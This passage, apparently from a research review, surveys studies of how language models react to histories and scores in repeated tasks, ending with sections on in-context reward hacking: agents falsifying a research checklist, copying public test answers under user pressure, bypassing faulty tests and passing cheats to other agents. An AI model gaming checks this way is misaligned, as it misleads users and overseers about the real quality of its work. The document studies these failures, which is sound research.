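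The second network added a free bridge between the two routes. A driver who crossed it avoided both fixed 210-point segments and instead used two segments that each cost 10 points multiplied by the number of drivers on them. With 18 drivers, such a segment costs at most 180 points, so crossing the bridge always minimizes an individual driver's cost. But when everyone crosses it, each driver's cost is 360 points, which is 60 more than in equilibrium without the bridge. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes all drivers worse off.

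The table shows the average number of drivers, out of 18, who took the bridge:

| Information in the history | Full chat | Compact list |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Human drivers in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.8, and the multiplicative weights algorithm, a form of Hedge, averaged 13.9. Telling the drivers their regret had a large effect, probably because regret, unlike a payoff, gives information about routes they did not take. But the histories that made GPT-4o better at minimising its own costs generally left the group with lower payoffs. The feedback that scored best on the usual measure would therefore have been the worst for stopping drivers from choosing selfishly.

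### Adaptation in some games and none in others

In February 2025, Buscemi and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large play ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma in five languages, with instructions to be "cooperative" or "selfish" and with three sets of penalties. Claude and Llama cooperated more as the rounds went on. Mistral showed a clear increase only in the mild version, where mutual cooperation reduced each player's penalty the most compared with mutual defection.

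The incentives do not easily explain how GPT-4o changed. It became more cooperative in the harsh version, where mutual cooperation saved each player only 3 points per round, and less cooperative in the other two, where it saved 4 and 6. In the Battle of the Sexes, all four models coordinated better as the game went on. By the end, Claude coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama still usually failed to.

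*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shown above. Penalties fell over the rounds for Claude, Llama and Mistral. GPT-4o started relatively cooperative and became less so. The two studies share software and several researchers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

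These changes show that the models did not just repeat their first move, but neither study reports a comparison with runs that had no history, so we can't conclude that the feedback caused the changes. The prompt also stated the current round number, and in some runs the total number of rounds, either of which could change a model's play without any learning. Whether the changes count as improvement depends on the measure, because rising mutual cooperation lowers both players' penalties but raises their regret.

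Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found no adaptation in the first-price auctions they ran for *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so they profit only if they bid less than the item is worth to them. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were drawn at random between 0 and 49. In theory, each should bid two-thirds of their value, but GPT-4o usually bid more.

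In most of the experiments, each auction was separate. In one experiment, GPT-4o took part in 15 auctions in a row. The prompt included its earlier values, bids and profits, everyone's bids, and an instruction to learn from them. The average error in its bids was 0.2523 times the average theoretical bid in the first five rounds and 0.2524 times in the last five. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and the best strategy is to bid one's true value, the average error went from 0.1282 to 0.1447, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

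The feedback did contain a reason to bid less. If the two rivals each bid a fixed fraction of their values, a bid of b wins with probability proportional to b² over the relevant range. For a bidder with value v, expected profit is then proportional to (v − b)b², which is highest at b = 2v/3, whatever fraction the rivals bid. Bidding a quarter more than this reduces expected profit by about 22%. But a bidder in a group of three wins only about five auctions in 15, each with a different value, so profits alone are weak evidence of overbidding. GPT-4o could have learned more from the list of past bids by working out how much less it could have bid and still won. Apparently it either did not do this or did not act on the result.

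Reasoning can remove this kind of error without any feedback. Shah and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, in single auctions. Its average error was 0.08% in first-price auctions and 0.20% in second-price auctions. Its error was still 30% in first-price auctions where the item has the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder has only a rough estimate. Repeating those last auctions would better test whether a reasoning model can learn from results, but Shah and colleagues ran repeated auctions only with GPT-4o.

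### Scoring better without losing a bias

A model can learn to score well while keeping a bias that does not affect its score. The hiring assistant described earlier, for example, prefers whichever of two equally good candidates is listed first. If its reward is the quality of the person hired, both choices earn the same amount. Its regret is therefore zero, and more rounds will give it no reason to change. Feedback on results can remove this bias only if the bias sometimes leads the assistant to choose a worse candidate.

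Proverbio and colleagues' results show why researchers need to measure the two things separately. The language of the prompt does not affect the best strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet pairs of Claude agents told to be cooperative had the lowest penalties of all in English and the highest in the other four languages. Claude's average penalty fell over the rounds, but its total penalties differed greatly by language. The totals cover all ten rounds, so they do not show whether the gap narrowed towards the end.

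In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tracked a bias over repeated trials. They divided 64 agents running GPT-4o mini into two groups with arbitrary labels. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one version, the first option gave 18 points to one recipient and 6 to the other, and the seventh gave each 12. The agent received nothing from its choice. After each trial, it wrote a short reflection, which the software stored for later trials.

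When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose close to the middle, with an average option number of about 6.8. When one recipient came from the agent's own group and one from the other, the average was 4.2, or roughly 15 points for the agent's group member and 9 for the outsider. Reversing the payoffs moved the agents' choices to the opposite end, so a preference for low option numbers does not explain the result. The favouritism grew steadily from the early trials to the late ones.

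In another condition, Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Choices between an agent and a human averaged 6.7, no different from choices within a group. Any remaining differences between the two kinds of choice shrank over the trials.

The important difference between the conditions was the description of the other group. Both had the same number of trials, the same payoffs and written reflections, so repetition alone cannot explain why the bias grew in one condition and faded in the other. The group sizes also differed, because all 64 agents belonged to a single group in the human condition, but this seems a less likely cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that telling the model the others are human activates a norm of fairness it learned in training.

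Wang and colleagues attribute the growth of the bias to the agents' stored reflections. One agent explained an extreme choice by writing that it wanted to support its own group member the most. If a reflection includes such a reason, the agent will read it before its next choice, and nothing in the task penalises favouritism. This explanation is plausible, but they did not run the same trials without the stored reflections, which would show whether the reflections had strengthened the bias.

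## Do a model's own earlier answers reduce its bias or fix it in place?

The agents that increasingly favoured their own group received no score for doing so, and had only a record of their own choices and reasons. Many deployed models work with similar records, for example when an assistant judges a long queue of forum comments in one conversation. Without outside scores, the record can reduce a bias only if the model can detect that bias in its earlier choices.

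### Balancing repeated answers

If a user asks GPT-4o for a random digit, it answers 7 about 70% of the time. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stop doing this when they can see their earlier answers. They asked eight models from 2024 each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a row in a single conversation. They shuffled the order of the options, kept the wording otherwise the same, and gave no feedback on the answers. In the single conversation, GPT-4o gave each digit about 10% of the time.

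The B-score of an answer a measures this change:

B-score(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

P_single(a) is the share of separate conversations in which the model gives answer a, and P_multi(a) is the share of turns in the long conversation in which it gives that answer. For the digit 7, the score P_single(a) − P_multi(a) is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. If GPT-4o never gives a digit in separate conversations but gives it in 10% of turns in the long one, that digit scores −0.10.

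The 36 questions covered nine topics, each in four versions. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the answer that was its favourite in separate conversations:

| Type of question | Example | Separate conversations | One long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Generate a random digit | 77% | 29% |
| Opinion | Which digit do you prefer? | 89% | 68% |
| Hard fact | What is the 50th decimal digit of pi? | 68% | 39% |
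| Easy fact | Which digit is the only even prime? | Nearly always correct | Nearly always correct |

A record of the model's earlier answers helps most with random choices, because a string of sevens is obviously not random and the model can fix it by picking another number. Adding randomness to the model's output worked less well, since GPT-4o still answered 7 about 40% of the time at the highest setting that Vo and colleagues tried. But an even spread of answers doesn't show that the model is choosing randomly, because counting from 0 to 9 over and over would also produce one. The record also can't help with the first answer in a conversation, so if a million people each ask once, most of them will still get a 7.

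The results for hard questions are more ambiguous. The wrong answers that the eight models favoured became 15 percentage points less common on average, but other wrong answers may have replaced some of them. Vo and colleagues suggest that the model reconsiders its answer, but the repeated question may instead act as a hint that the answer was wrong and lead the model to try the other options.

The B-score also can't distinguish a preference from a stubborn bias. When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to vote for Trump or Biden in an imaginary election, it chose Biden in every turn, so the B-score was zero. They take this as a sign of a genuine preference, but a bias too strong for the model's earlier answers to shift would also score zero.

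They also used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, with questions that don't give enough information to choose between two people. They removed the "unknown" option, so models had to pick someone. Models picked the favoured person 94% of the time in separate conversations and 77% of the time in the long one. The stereotype weakened but remained, and alternating between the two people is no better justified, because the questions give no grounds for choosing either.

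### Judging after a run of similar verdicts

A code reviewer that has rejected ten submissions in a row may be too strict, or the submissions may all have been bad. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied how earlier verdicts affect the next one. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes or no to whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each item in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, which Temkit wrote into the conversation as if the model had made them. These earlier judgments were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or an even mix.

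The conversation history changed a model's most common verdict in 15% of cases overall and 29% in code review. A few verdicts would have changed by chance, because Temkit sampled each one only ten times. The effect was about twice as strong on borderline items, where the model's verdicts already varied between fresh conversations.

Fifty earlier judgments had no more effect than five. In two small models, five one-sided judgments had about the same effect wherever they appeared in a conversation of 50 judgments. This conflicts with the Bayesian account of how models use earlier answers, which predicts that 50 should count for far more than five. The models seem to have picked up an overall pattern rather than added up evidence. Temkit did not test histories shorter than five, so one or two judgments may be enough.

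The direction of the history's effect is less clear. Temkit reports that a mostly "no" history lowered the share of "yes" verdicts by 11 points, a mostly "yes" history raised it by 5, and an even mix lowered it by 10. The even mix is the fairest baseline for judging a one-sided history. Compared with it, the mostly "no" history lowered the share by only one more point, while the mostly "yes" history raised it by 15 points.

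Even these directions are uncertain. The formula printed in the paper would reverse the sign of the figures for the "no" and mixed histories. In a separate check on two small models, "Yes" became more likely as the first word of the reply even after mostly "no" verdicts. The study is therefore stronger evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones than that they pull later ones toward the majority.

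A smaller test did not show errors building on each other. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, where they could read their own earlier verdicts. When the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes this rise to the models' own answers pushing them increasingly toward "no". But an unbiased judge would show much the same rise, because the items were getting worse. Overall, the verdicts also did not differ significantly from those in fresh conversations. When Temkit mixed good and bad items, the verdicts differed from those in fresh conversations, but the difference did not grow as the conversation went on.

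### Sticking to a visible answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that models favour what they have already said. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt either showed the model its answer or replaced the answer with "xx". It could also include advice from a fictional model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

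When Gemma could see its earlier answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer. When advice contradicted the answer, Gemma switched 39% of the time if the answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new evidence about the question, yet raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points.

Simple copying does not fully explain this. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% for its real answers.

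In the most informative control, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden, so seeing an answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer appeared to be its own.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

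0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer, disagreement changed its confidence by an average of 2.6 times as much as the rule implied. In this example, a drop of that size would take its confidence to 37%, low enough to make it switch. Gemma usually followed even an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, when its own confidence was below 77%. Agreement changed its confidence by roughly the amount the rule implied.

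Gemma still overreacted to disagreement when it could see its earlier answer. Its response was about twice the correct size after Kumaran and colleagues adjusted for the boost in confidence. A model can therefore stick too firmly to its answer when no one objects and still give in too easily when someone does. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

### Reviewing work in the session that produced it

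Coding agents often check their own work before submitting it, and a preference for their own answers could make these checks unreliable. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites two earlier studies of self-correction. In the first, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), models could not reliably fix their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. In the second, a later study by Tsui, open models often missed an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from outside.

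In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. When the patch appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation, models rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose most for broken patches, which are the ones a check most needs to catch. In another test, some patches followed malicious instructions hidden in the code, and in one setting models were five times as likely to approve these when the patch appeared to be their own. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently help.

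The bias appeared only when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own turn. Telling the model that it had written the patch was not enough. This seems at odds with Kumaran and colleagues' control, in which the effect depended on a statement about authorship. Both findings would make sense if a model treats whatever appears in its own turns as its own work unless the prompt says otherwise. But the tasks and most of the models differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

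Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when a model had produced the work itself, and little or none when they put someone else's work in the model's turn. Experiments with scripted histories, such as Temkit's main test, may therefore underestimate how strongly a model's real answers affect it.

A fresh session is an obvious remedy, but Song's own experiment gives it only modest support. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them under several conditions. Song scored each review with F1, a measure that combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors that the review found:

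| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request as well | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after reading the first | 21.7% |

The fresh review was reliably better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance. Song had reported a clear advantage in an earlier version of the paper, then excluded one batch of reviews after failing to verify where its records came from. The fresh reviews were also in English and the same-session ones in Korean, which could have affected the scores in either direction. Song planted the errors, so Claude was not reviewing its own mistakes, which is where Khullar and colleagues found the most bias.

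A developer could instead remove the model's past replies from the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary. GPT-5 often judged the new responses to be as good as those written with the full history, and sometimes better. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. When the model could see its old code, it carried over a setting that didn't belong and introduced a bug, but without that code it wrote the new version correctly. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, made responses much worse.

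Removing past answers would also remove the record that let GPT-4o detect that it kept choosing 7. A short summary such as "the assistant chose 7" may avoid this problem, since it keeps the choice but leaves out the reasoning behind it.

### Ordering stock with feedback

Information about results doesn't necessarily correct a biased judgment either. In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders q units of a product before it knows the demand, d. It pays a cost c for each unit, sells at a price p, and throws away whatever is left. Its profit is

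p · min(q, d) − c · q

An extra unit is worth ordering as long as its price times the chance of selling it exceeds its cost. The best order q* is therefore the one at which

P(d ≤ q*) = (p − c) / p

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, set the price at 12 francs and the cost at 3 or 9. In one version, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, so the best order was 225 at the low cost and 75 at the high cost. The models placed orders over 15 rounds. After each round, they learned the demand, their profit and their total profit so far. The table shows the average orders, with results from an earlier experiment on people:

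| Who placed the orders | Cost of 3 (best order 225) | Cost of 9 (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

All three models ordered too close to the average demand of about 150, a well-known human bias. This was expensive at the higher cost, where always ordering 75 units would earn about 114 francs per round on average and always ordering 175 would lose about 84. Any fixed order above about 151 loses money in the long run, and each model's average order was above that.

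The feedback hardly reduced these errors. At the higher cost, GPT-4's average distance from the best order grew by 0.8 units per round, and GPT-4o's grew by 0.1. LLaMA-8B's shrank by 0.4 units per round, a small change compared with its average error of 83. At the lower cost, all three models' errors grew slightly. As an exception, GPT-4 improved by 1.9 units per round in one version with a skewed demand pattern.

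The models reacted to the feedback, but mostly to the wrong part of it. After its largest misses, GPT-4o moved its next order toward the latest demand in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the order of the cost conditions. People did so in 17% to 38%. Each round's demand was drawn independently from a range stated in the prompt, so the latest figure did not help predict the next one.

This was a limited test of how a record of earlier rounds affects the models, because the published prompt shows only the previous round's result and the running total. The models could not compare demand across several rounds or see which orders had lost money. Liu and colleagues also report no runs without feedback, so the small changes over time may have had a cause other than feedback.

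The formula for the best order helped GPT-4o far more than the results of its own orders did. In a version of the task with demand between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best when the prompt included the formula. GPT-4 did not benefit as reliably. In one condition, its error grew by 1.2 units per round even with the formula in the prompt.

### When a record can reveal a bias

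Whether a record of past answers helps depends partly on whether the model can tell from the record alone that it is biased, and partly on whether the task rewards variety or has a single right answer.

The hiring assistant that prefers whichever candidate is listed first shows how a record can expose a bias. Suppose it has compared 20 pairs of candidates in one conversation, listed in random order, and chosen the first candidate 18 times. A fair assistant would choose the first candidate that often in only about one conversation in 5,000, so the record is strong evidence of bias even if nobody has scored the choices. If the assistant instead judges applicants one at a time and rejects 18 out of 20, it may be too harsh or the applicants may be weak. More verdicts of the same kind won't show which, so the company would need outside evidence, such as the assistant's verdicts on a few applicants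 whose quality the company already knows.

Even a visible imbalance doesn't always need correcting. A random digit should vary from one answer to the next, but a reviewer who has rightly rejected ten bad programs shouldn't approve the eleventh for the sake of balance. Temkit found that one model, Qwen3 4B, tended to move away from the majority verdict in its history. That tendency would improve a model's random digits but worsen its code reviews.

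Vo and colleagues' results on easy questions suggest that a model's earlier answers usually have little influence when it can already answer correctly. The risk is greater on hard or borderline cases, where the model has little else to base its answer on. Handling these cases in separate conversations is safer, while letting the model see its earlier answers is more useful for choices that should balance out, such as which of two equally good candidates to put first.

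## Does repeated scoring teach a model to game the score?

A score gives a model an outside judgment of its answers, which a record of those answers alone does not. The model can respond to a low score by doing better work or by finding some other way to raise the number. Researchers call the second response in-context reward hacking when it develops over repeated attempts while the model's weights stay fixed.

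### Early experiments

Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described two forms of score gaming in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In output refinement, a model repeatedly rewrites its work for a higher score and causes harm that the score doesn't measure. In one experiment, a model rewrote tweets to attract more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets also became more toxic. In policy refinement, the model changes its method. For example, an agent that gets a missing-permissions error may look for a way around the restriction.

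In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a different group (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores with people's. One copy of GPT-3.5 edited college application essays, while another scored them from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes. The researchers ran five rounds of editing on 23 essays by real applicants. People then scored each version against the same rubric without seeing the conversation. The model judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller and the human scores were rising by the end.

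Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge had the same blind spots, so the edits drifted toward writing that both overrated. But in one of their controls, a fresh copy of the judge that had not read the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones. If the edits had exploited GPT-3.5's blind spots, the fresh copy should have overrated them too. It seems more likely that the original judge gave higher scores because it had read its own advice and the author's edits following it. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant when author and judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds, which neither explanation easily accounts for. In any case, a developer could have avoided most of the inflation by using a fresh copy to score each version.

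*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of policy refinement. In its main task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist of research work to make unfinished work look finished. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to improve, and tried again with all of this in its context. gpt-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with reflection. For three stronger OpenAI models, reflection raised the rate from barely above zero to as much as 97%.

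More attempts raise the share of runs with at least one exploit even without feedback, but that can't explain the result for gpt-4o-mini. With no exploits in 10,000 attempts, its true rate was probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would include an exploit less than 0.3% of the time. Something in the loop made the exploit more likely, but it may not have been the score. The loop also included the failed attempt and an instruction to reflect, and McKee-Reid and colleagues didn't test the three separately. Without retraining, neither gpt-4o nor gpt-4o-mini edited the code that calculated the reward, which was the most serious exploit available.

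### Pressure to raise a public score

Coding agents now work for many rounds while the user watches little except a score. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, built AgentPressureBench to test how agents behave in this setting, using 34 tasks from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The agent receives training data, a weak program to improve, and a public evaluation set that includes the correct answers. A private evaluation set stays hidden. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. Building a better predictor should raise the scores on both sets, while using the public answers as a shortcut raises only the public score.

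Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each of 34 tasks, for 1,326 runs. In 403 of them (30%), the agent exploited the public answers at least once. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its rates for each model family fit 403.) Exploitation occurred in every task and with 12 of the 13 agents. OpenAI's GPT models exploited in 61.0% of runs and Anthropic's Claude models in 27.3%, while the older Llama and DeepSeek models rarely did. GPT-5.4, which acted as the judge, agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 92% of the rounds they checked, and most of its errors were missed exploits.

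In a simpler version with one short program, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the answers in all ten runs. The public score reached 100% every time, while accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%.

Chen and colleagues varied the user's tone to test the effect of pressure. Four agents attempted three tasks once at each level of pressure, so each row below covers 12 runs.

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
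|---|---|---|
| Polite | 25.0% | 19.67 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| Insistent | 75.0% | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 |

The difference between polite and insistent users, three runs against nine, is suggestive but small. The drop with abusive users may be due to chance. The agents received their scores in every condition, so the experiment measures the effect of the user's reaction to the score, not the effect of the score alone.

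Roth and colleagues raised the stakes differently and found little effect. When they told models at the start of a game that failure would lead to punishment or replacement, Claude and Gemini hacked slightly less often. Complaints after every score may have more effect than a single threat at the start, though the tasks also differed.

Chen and colleagues' standard instructions did not forbid using the public answers, so some agents may have assumed they were allowed to. In a further test on the same three tasks, all 12 runs under the standard instructions were exploitative. A reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test set lowered the share to 75%, and an explicit ban lowered it to 8.3%, or one run in 12. In one run with the ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the answers, reread the instruction and decided against it. With only the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it should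 not train on the answers, then copied them into its submission, which received a perfect public score and a private score of 0.01.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour on a task with recordings of Quran recitation. Coding agents wrote code to fit a visible measure, and testing on held-out data revealed that they had done so.

### More feedback or more chances?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides a better test of feedback because it compares runs with and without it. The researchers altered the tests in existing sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. When they allowed repeated submissions with reports of failed tests, the average cheating rate across models rose from 33% to 38%. On the unaltered tasks, the rate of honest passes rose from 80% to 83%.

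If one cheat does as much harm as one honest pass does good, the repeated submissions are worth having unless more than three-eighths of the tasks have faulty tests. But a run with several submissions has several chances to pass, so the rates of cheating and honest passes could both have risen even if the models had learned nothing from the reports.

One experiment in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful control. A planner model described how to solve a problem, and a coder model wrote the program. If the program failed, the coder read the failure report and tried again. With an ordinary planner, the coders bypassed the tests on at most 1% of problems, across 13 models. With a planner that had learned to cheat in earlier reinforcement learning and could also revise its plan after each failure, Llama-3.3-70B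 bypassed the tests on 41% of problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19%.

Repeated failure reports therefore led to very little gaming until someone suggested bypassing the tests. This result covers only three known ways of bypassing them, so the coders may have used other shortcuts. In AgentPressureBench, the answers were in a file the agent had to work with, whereas Hu and colleagues' coders would have had to think of the bypass themselves. Repeated scoring seems to produce gaming mainly when the shortcut is easy to notice.

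Longer projects offer more shortcuts. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build 30 substantial programs, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers define the gap as

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test is the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly every agent ended with an almost perfect visible score. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points. More rounds of work did not remove the gap, and in several settings it grew.

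Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap, but it also includes honest failure. An agent that tries to make the features work together and fails has the same gap as one that never tried. Some cases were clearly gaming, such as a 2,900-line program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. The other cases still matter to the user because the visible score no longer tracks the program's quality.

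Work can also get worse over rounds without gaming. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents chose training data for another model. Of the searches that continued after their best result, 78% finished with a worse one. No search can finish above its own best, so this is evidence of unreliable progress but doesn't establish a steady decline.

Selection by score can even coincide with less gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the software that directs their own work, and a grade determined which versions were kept. Later versions hacked less on 38 GPU-programming cases that the grade did not cover. The researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the drop, but they found no sign that the versions had exploited the grade. If the grade was hard to game, selection may have favoured better methods over shortcuts.

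### What a first cheat changes

In Roth and colleagues' ten-game Wordle runs, a model that had opened the answer file once almost always did so again. Some runs may have been more prone to hacking from the start, and the timing of the first hack gives a way to test this. If each run had a fixed chance of hacking in every game, a run with a 90% chance would get through its first three games without a hack only once in a thousand times. A run that first hacked in game four would therefore probably have a much lower chance, and would hack only occasionally afterwards.

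Roth and colleagues report that models often played several games before they found the file, and then hacked almost every time. This looks more like a change within each run than a fixed difference between runs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the published repeat rate pools all the runs, and those that hacked early contribute most of the later games. It also can't show whether the model had become more willing to cheat or had only learned how. Moving the file after the first hack would help separate these two explanations.

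Vaid's experiments on coding agents help separate the effect of knowing how to cheat from the effect of seeing cheating approved. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating and told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author or verdict attached, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. The effect was larger when agents read a single sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted. With no example to copy, 30 of the 68 agents that read this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that did not read it. When a team's record showed a cheat labelled as accepted, nearly all agents cheated. Knowing a method increased cheating, but a sign of approval seems to have mattered more. These figures come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

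Vaid also tested whether the effect outlasted the original problem. Agents first worked on a problem where the team's record either contained an accepted cheat or was empty. They then moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. Because Vaid decided which agents saw the cheat, the gap is good evidence that the earlier record raised misbehaviour on a problem whose solution it did not contain, which is entrenchment in the strict sense.

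The effect mostly disappeared in a fresh conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can pick up a cheat they have never tried themselves. The verdict attached to the cheat greatly affects whether they copy it, but most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

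Vaid then replaced the automatic verdicts with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw the results (34%) went on to cheat. Some of them might have cheated anyway. In Vaid's other experiments on the same model, between zero and 44% of agents cheated when the record was empty, depending partly on whether they had read the sentence about acceptance. Rejection clearly prevented the near-universal copying that followed acceptance, but the 34% rate is weak evidence that seeing a rejected cheat leads to more cheating than seeing an empty record.

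Seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat. When the record showed six teammates whose correct programs had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. An agent could infer from those failures that honest work would not pass.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest code from six neighbours. The code was shown without a verdict, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

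Hu and colleagues explain mathematically when a cheat should spread and when it should die out. Suppose each agent reads k programs that passed the tests, and a small share xₜ of the passing programs are cheats. The chance that the agent sees one cheat is then about k·xₜ. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent who sees one cheat submits a successful cheat of its own, and let u₀ be the chance that an agent who sees none solves the problem honestly. In the next round, the share of cheats among passing programs is approximately

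xₜ₊₁ ≈ R · xₜ, where R = k·θ₁ / u₀

A rare cheat becomes more common if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Suppose an agent reads five programs and has a 4% chance of copying a cheat. R is then 0.4 on problems it solves half the time, but 2 on problems it solves only 10% of the time. The agent is equally likely to copy a cheat in both cases, but on hard problems there are too few honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

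The derivation assumes that agents never cheat without an example, which Vaid's results contradict for some prompts, but it fits what Hu and colleagues observed. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as agents passed code along a chain. But on hard tasks, one kind of cheat became more common among successive copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro after the original cheating agent left. The code also accumulated comments justifying the cheat, which grew more persuasive along the chain.

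Failure reports made the models more likely to copy a teammate's bypass. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1% of its first submissions. Hu and colleagues then let it revise its failed submissions after reading the failure reports, and it used a bypass on up to 30% of those problems, depending on the number of examples and which agent had supplied them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from at most 4% to as much as 19%. Some increase was likely even without the reports, because the later figures cover harder problems and several attempts, and GPT-5.5's highest rate came with examples from an agent that was not part of the first test. But these differences probably don't account for the whole increase. A safety test that stops after the first submission would have missed most of this cheating.

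### Does capability help or harm?

The studies appear to conflict on whether stronger models game the score more. Among the 13 agents Chen and colleagues tested, those that performed better on the private data exploited the public answers more often. The rank correlation peaked at 0.77 over the first five rounds and was 0.72 over all 30. McKee-Reid and colleagues also found that stronger models discovered exploits sooner and more often. But in SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, and in the essay experiment, GPT-4's scores diverged less from human judgment than GPT-3.5's did.

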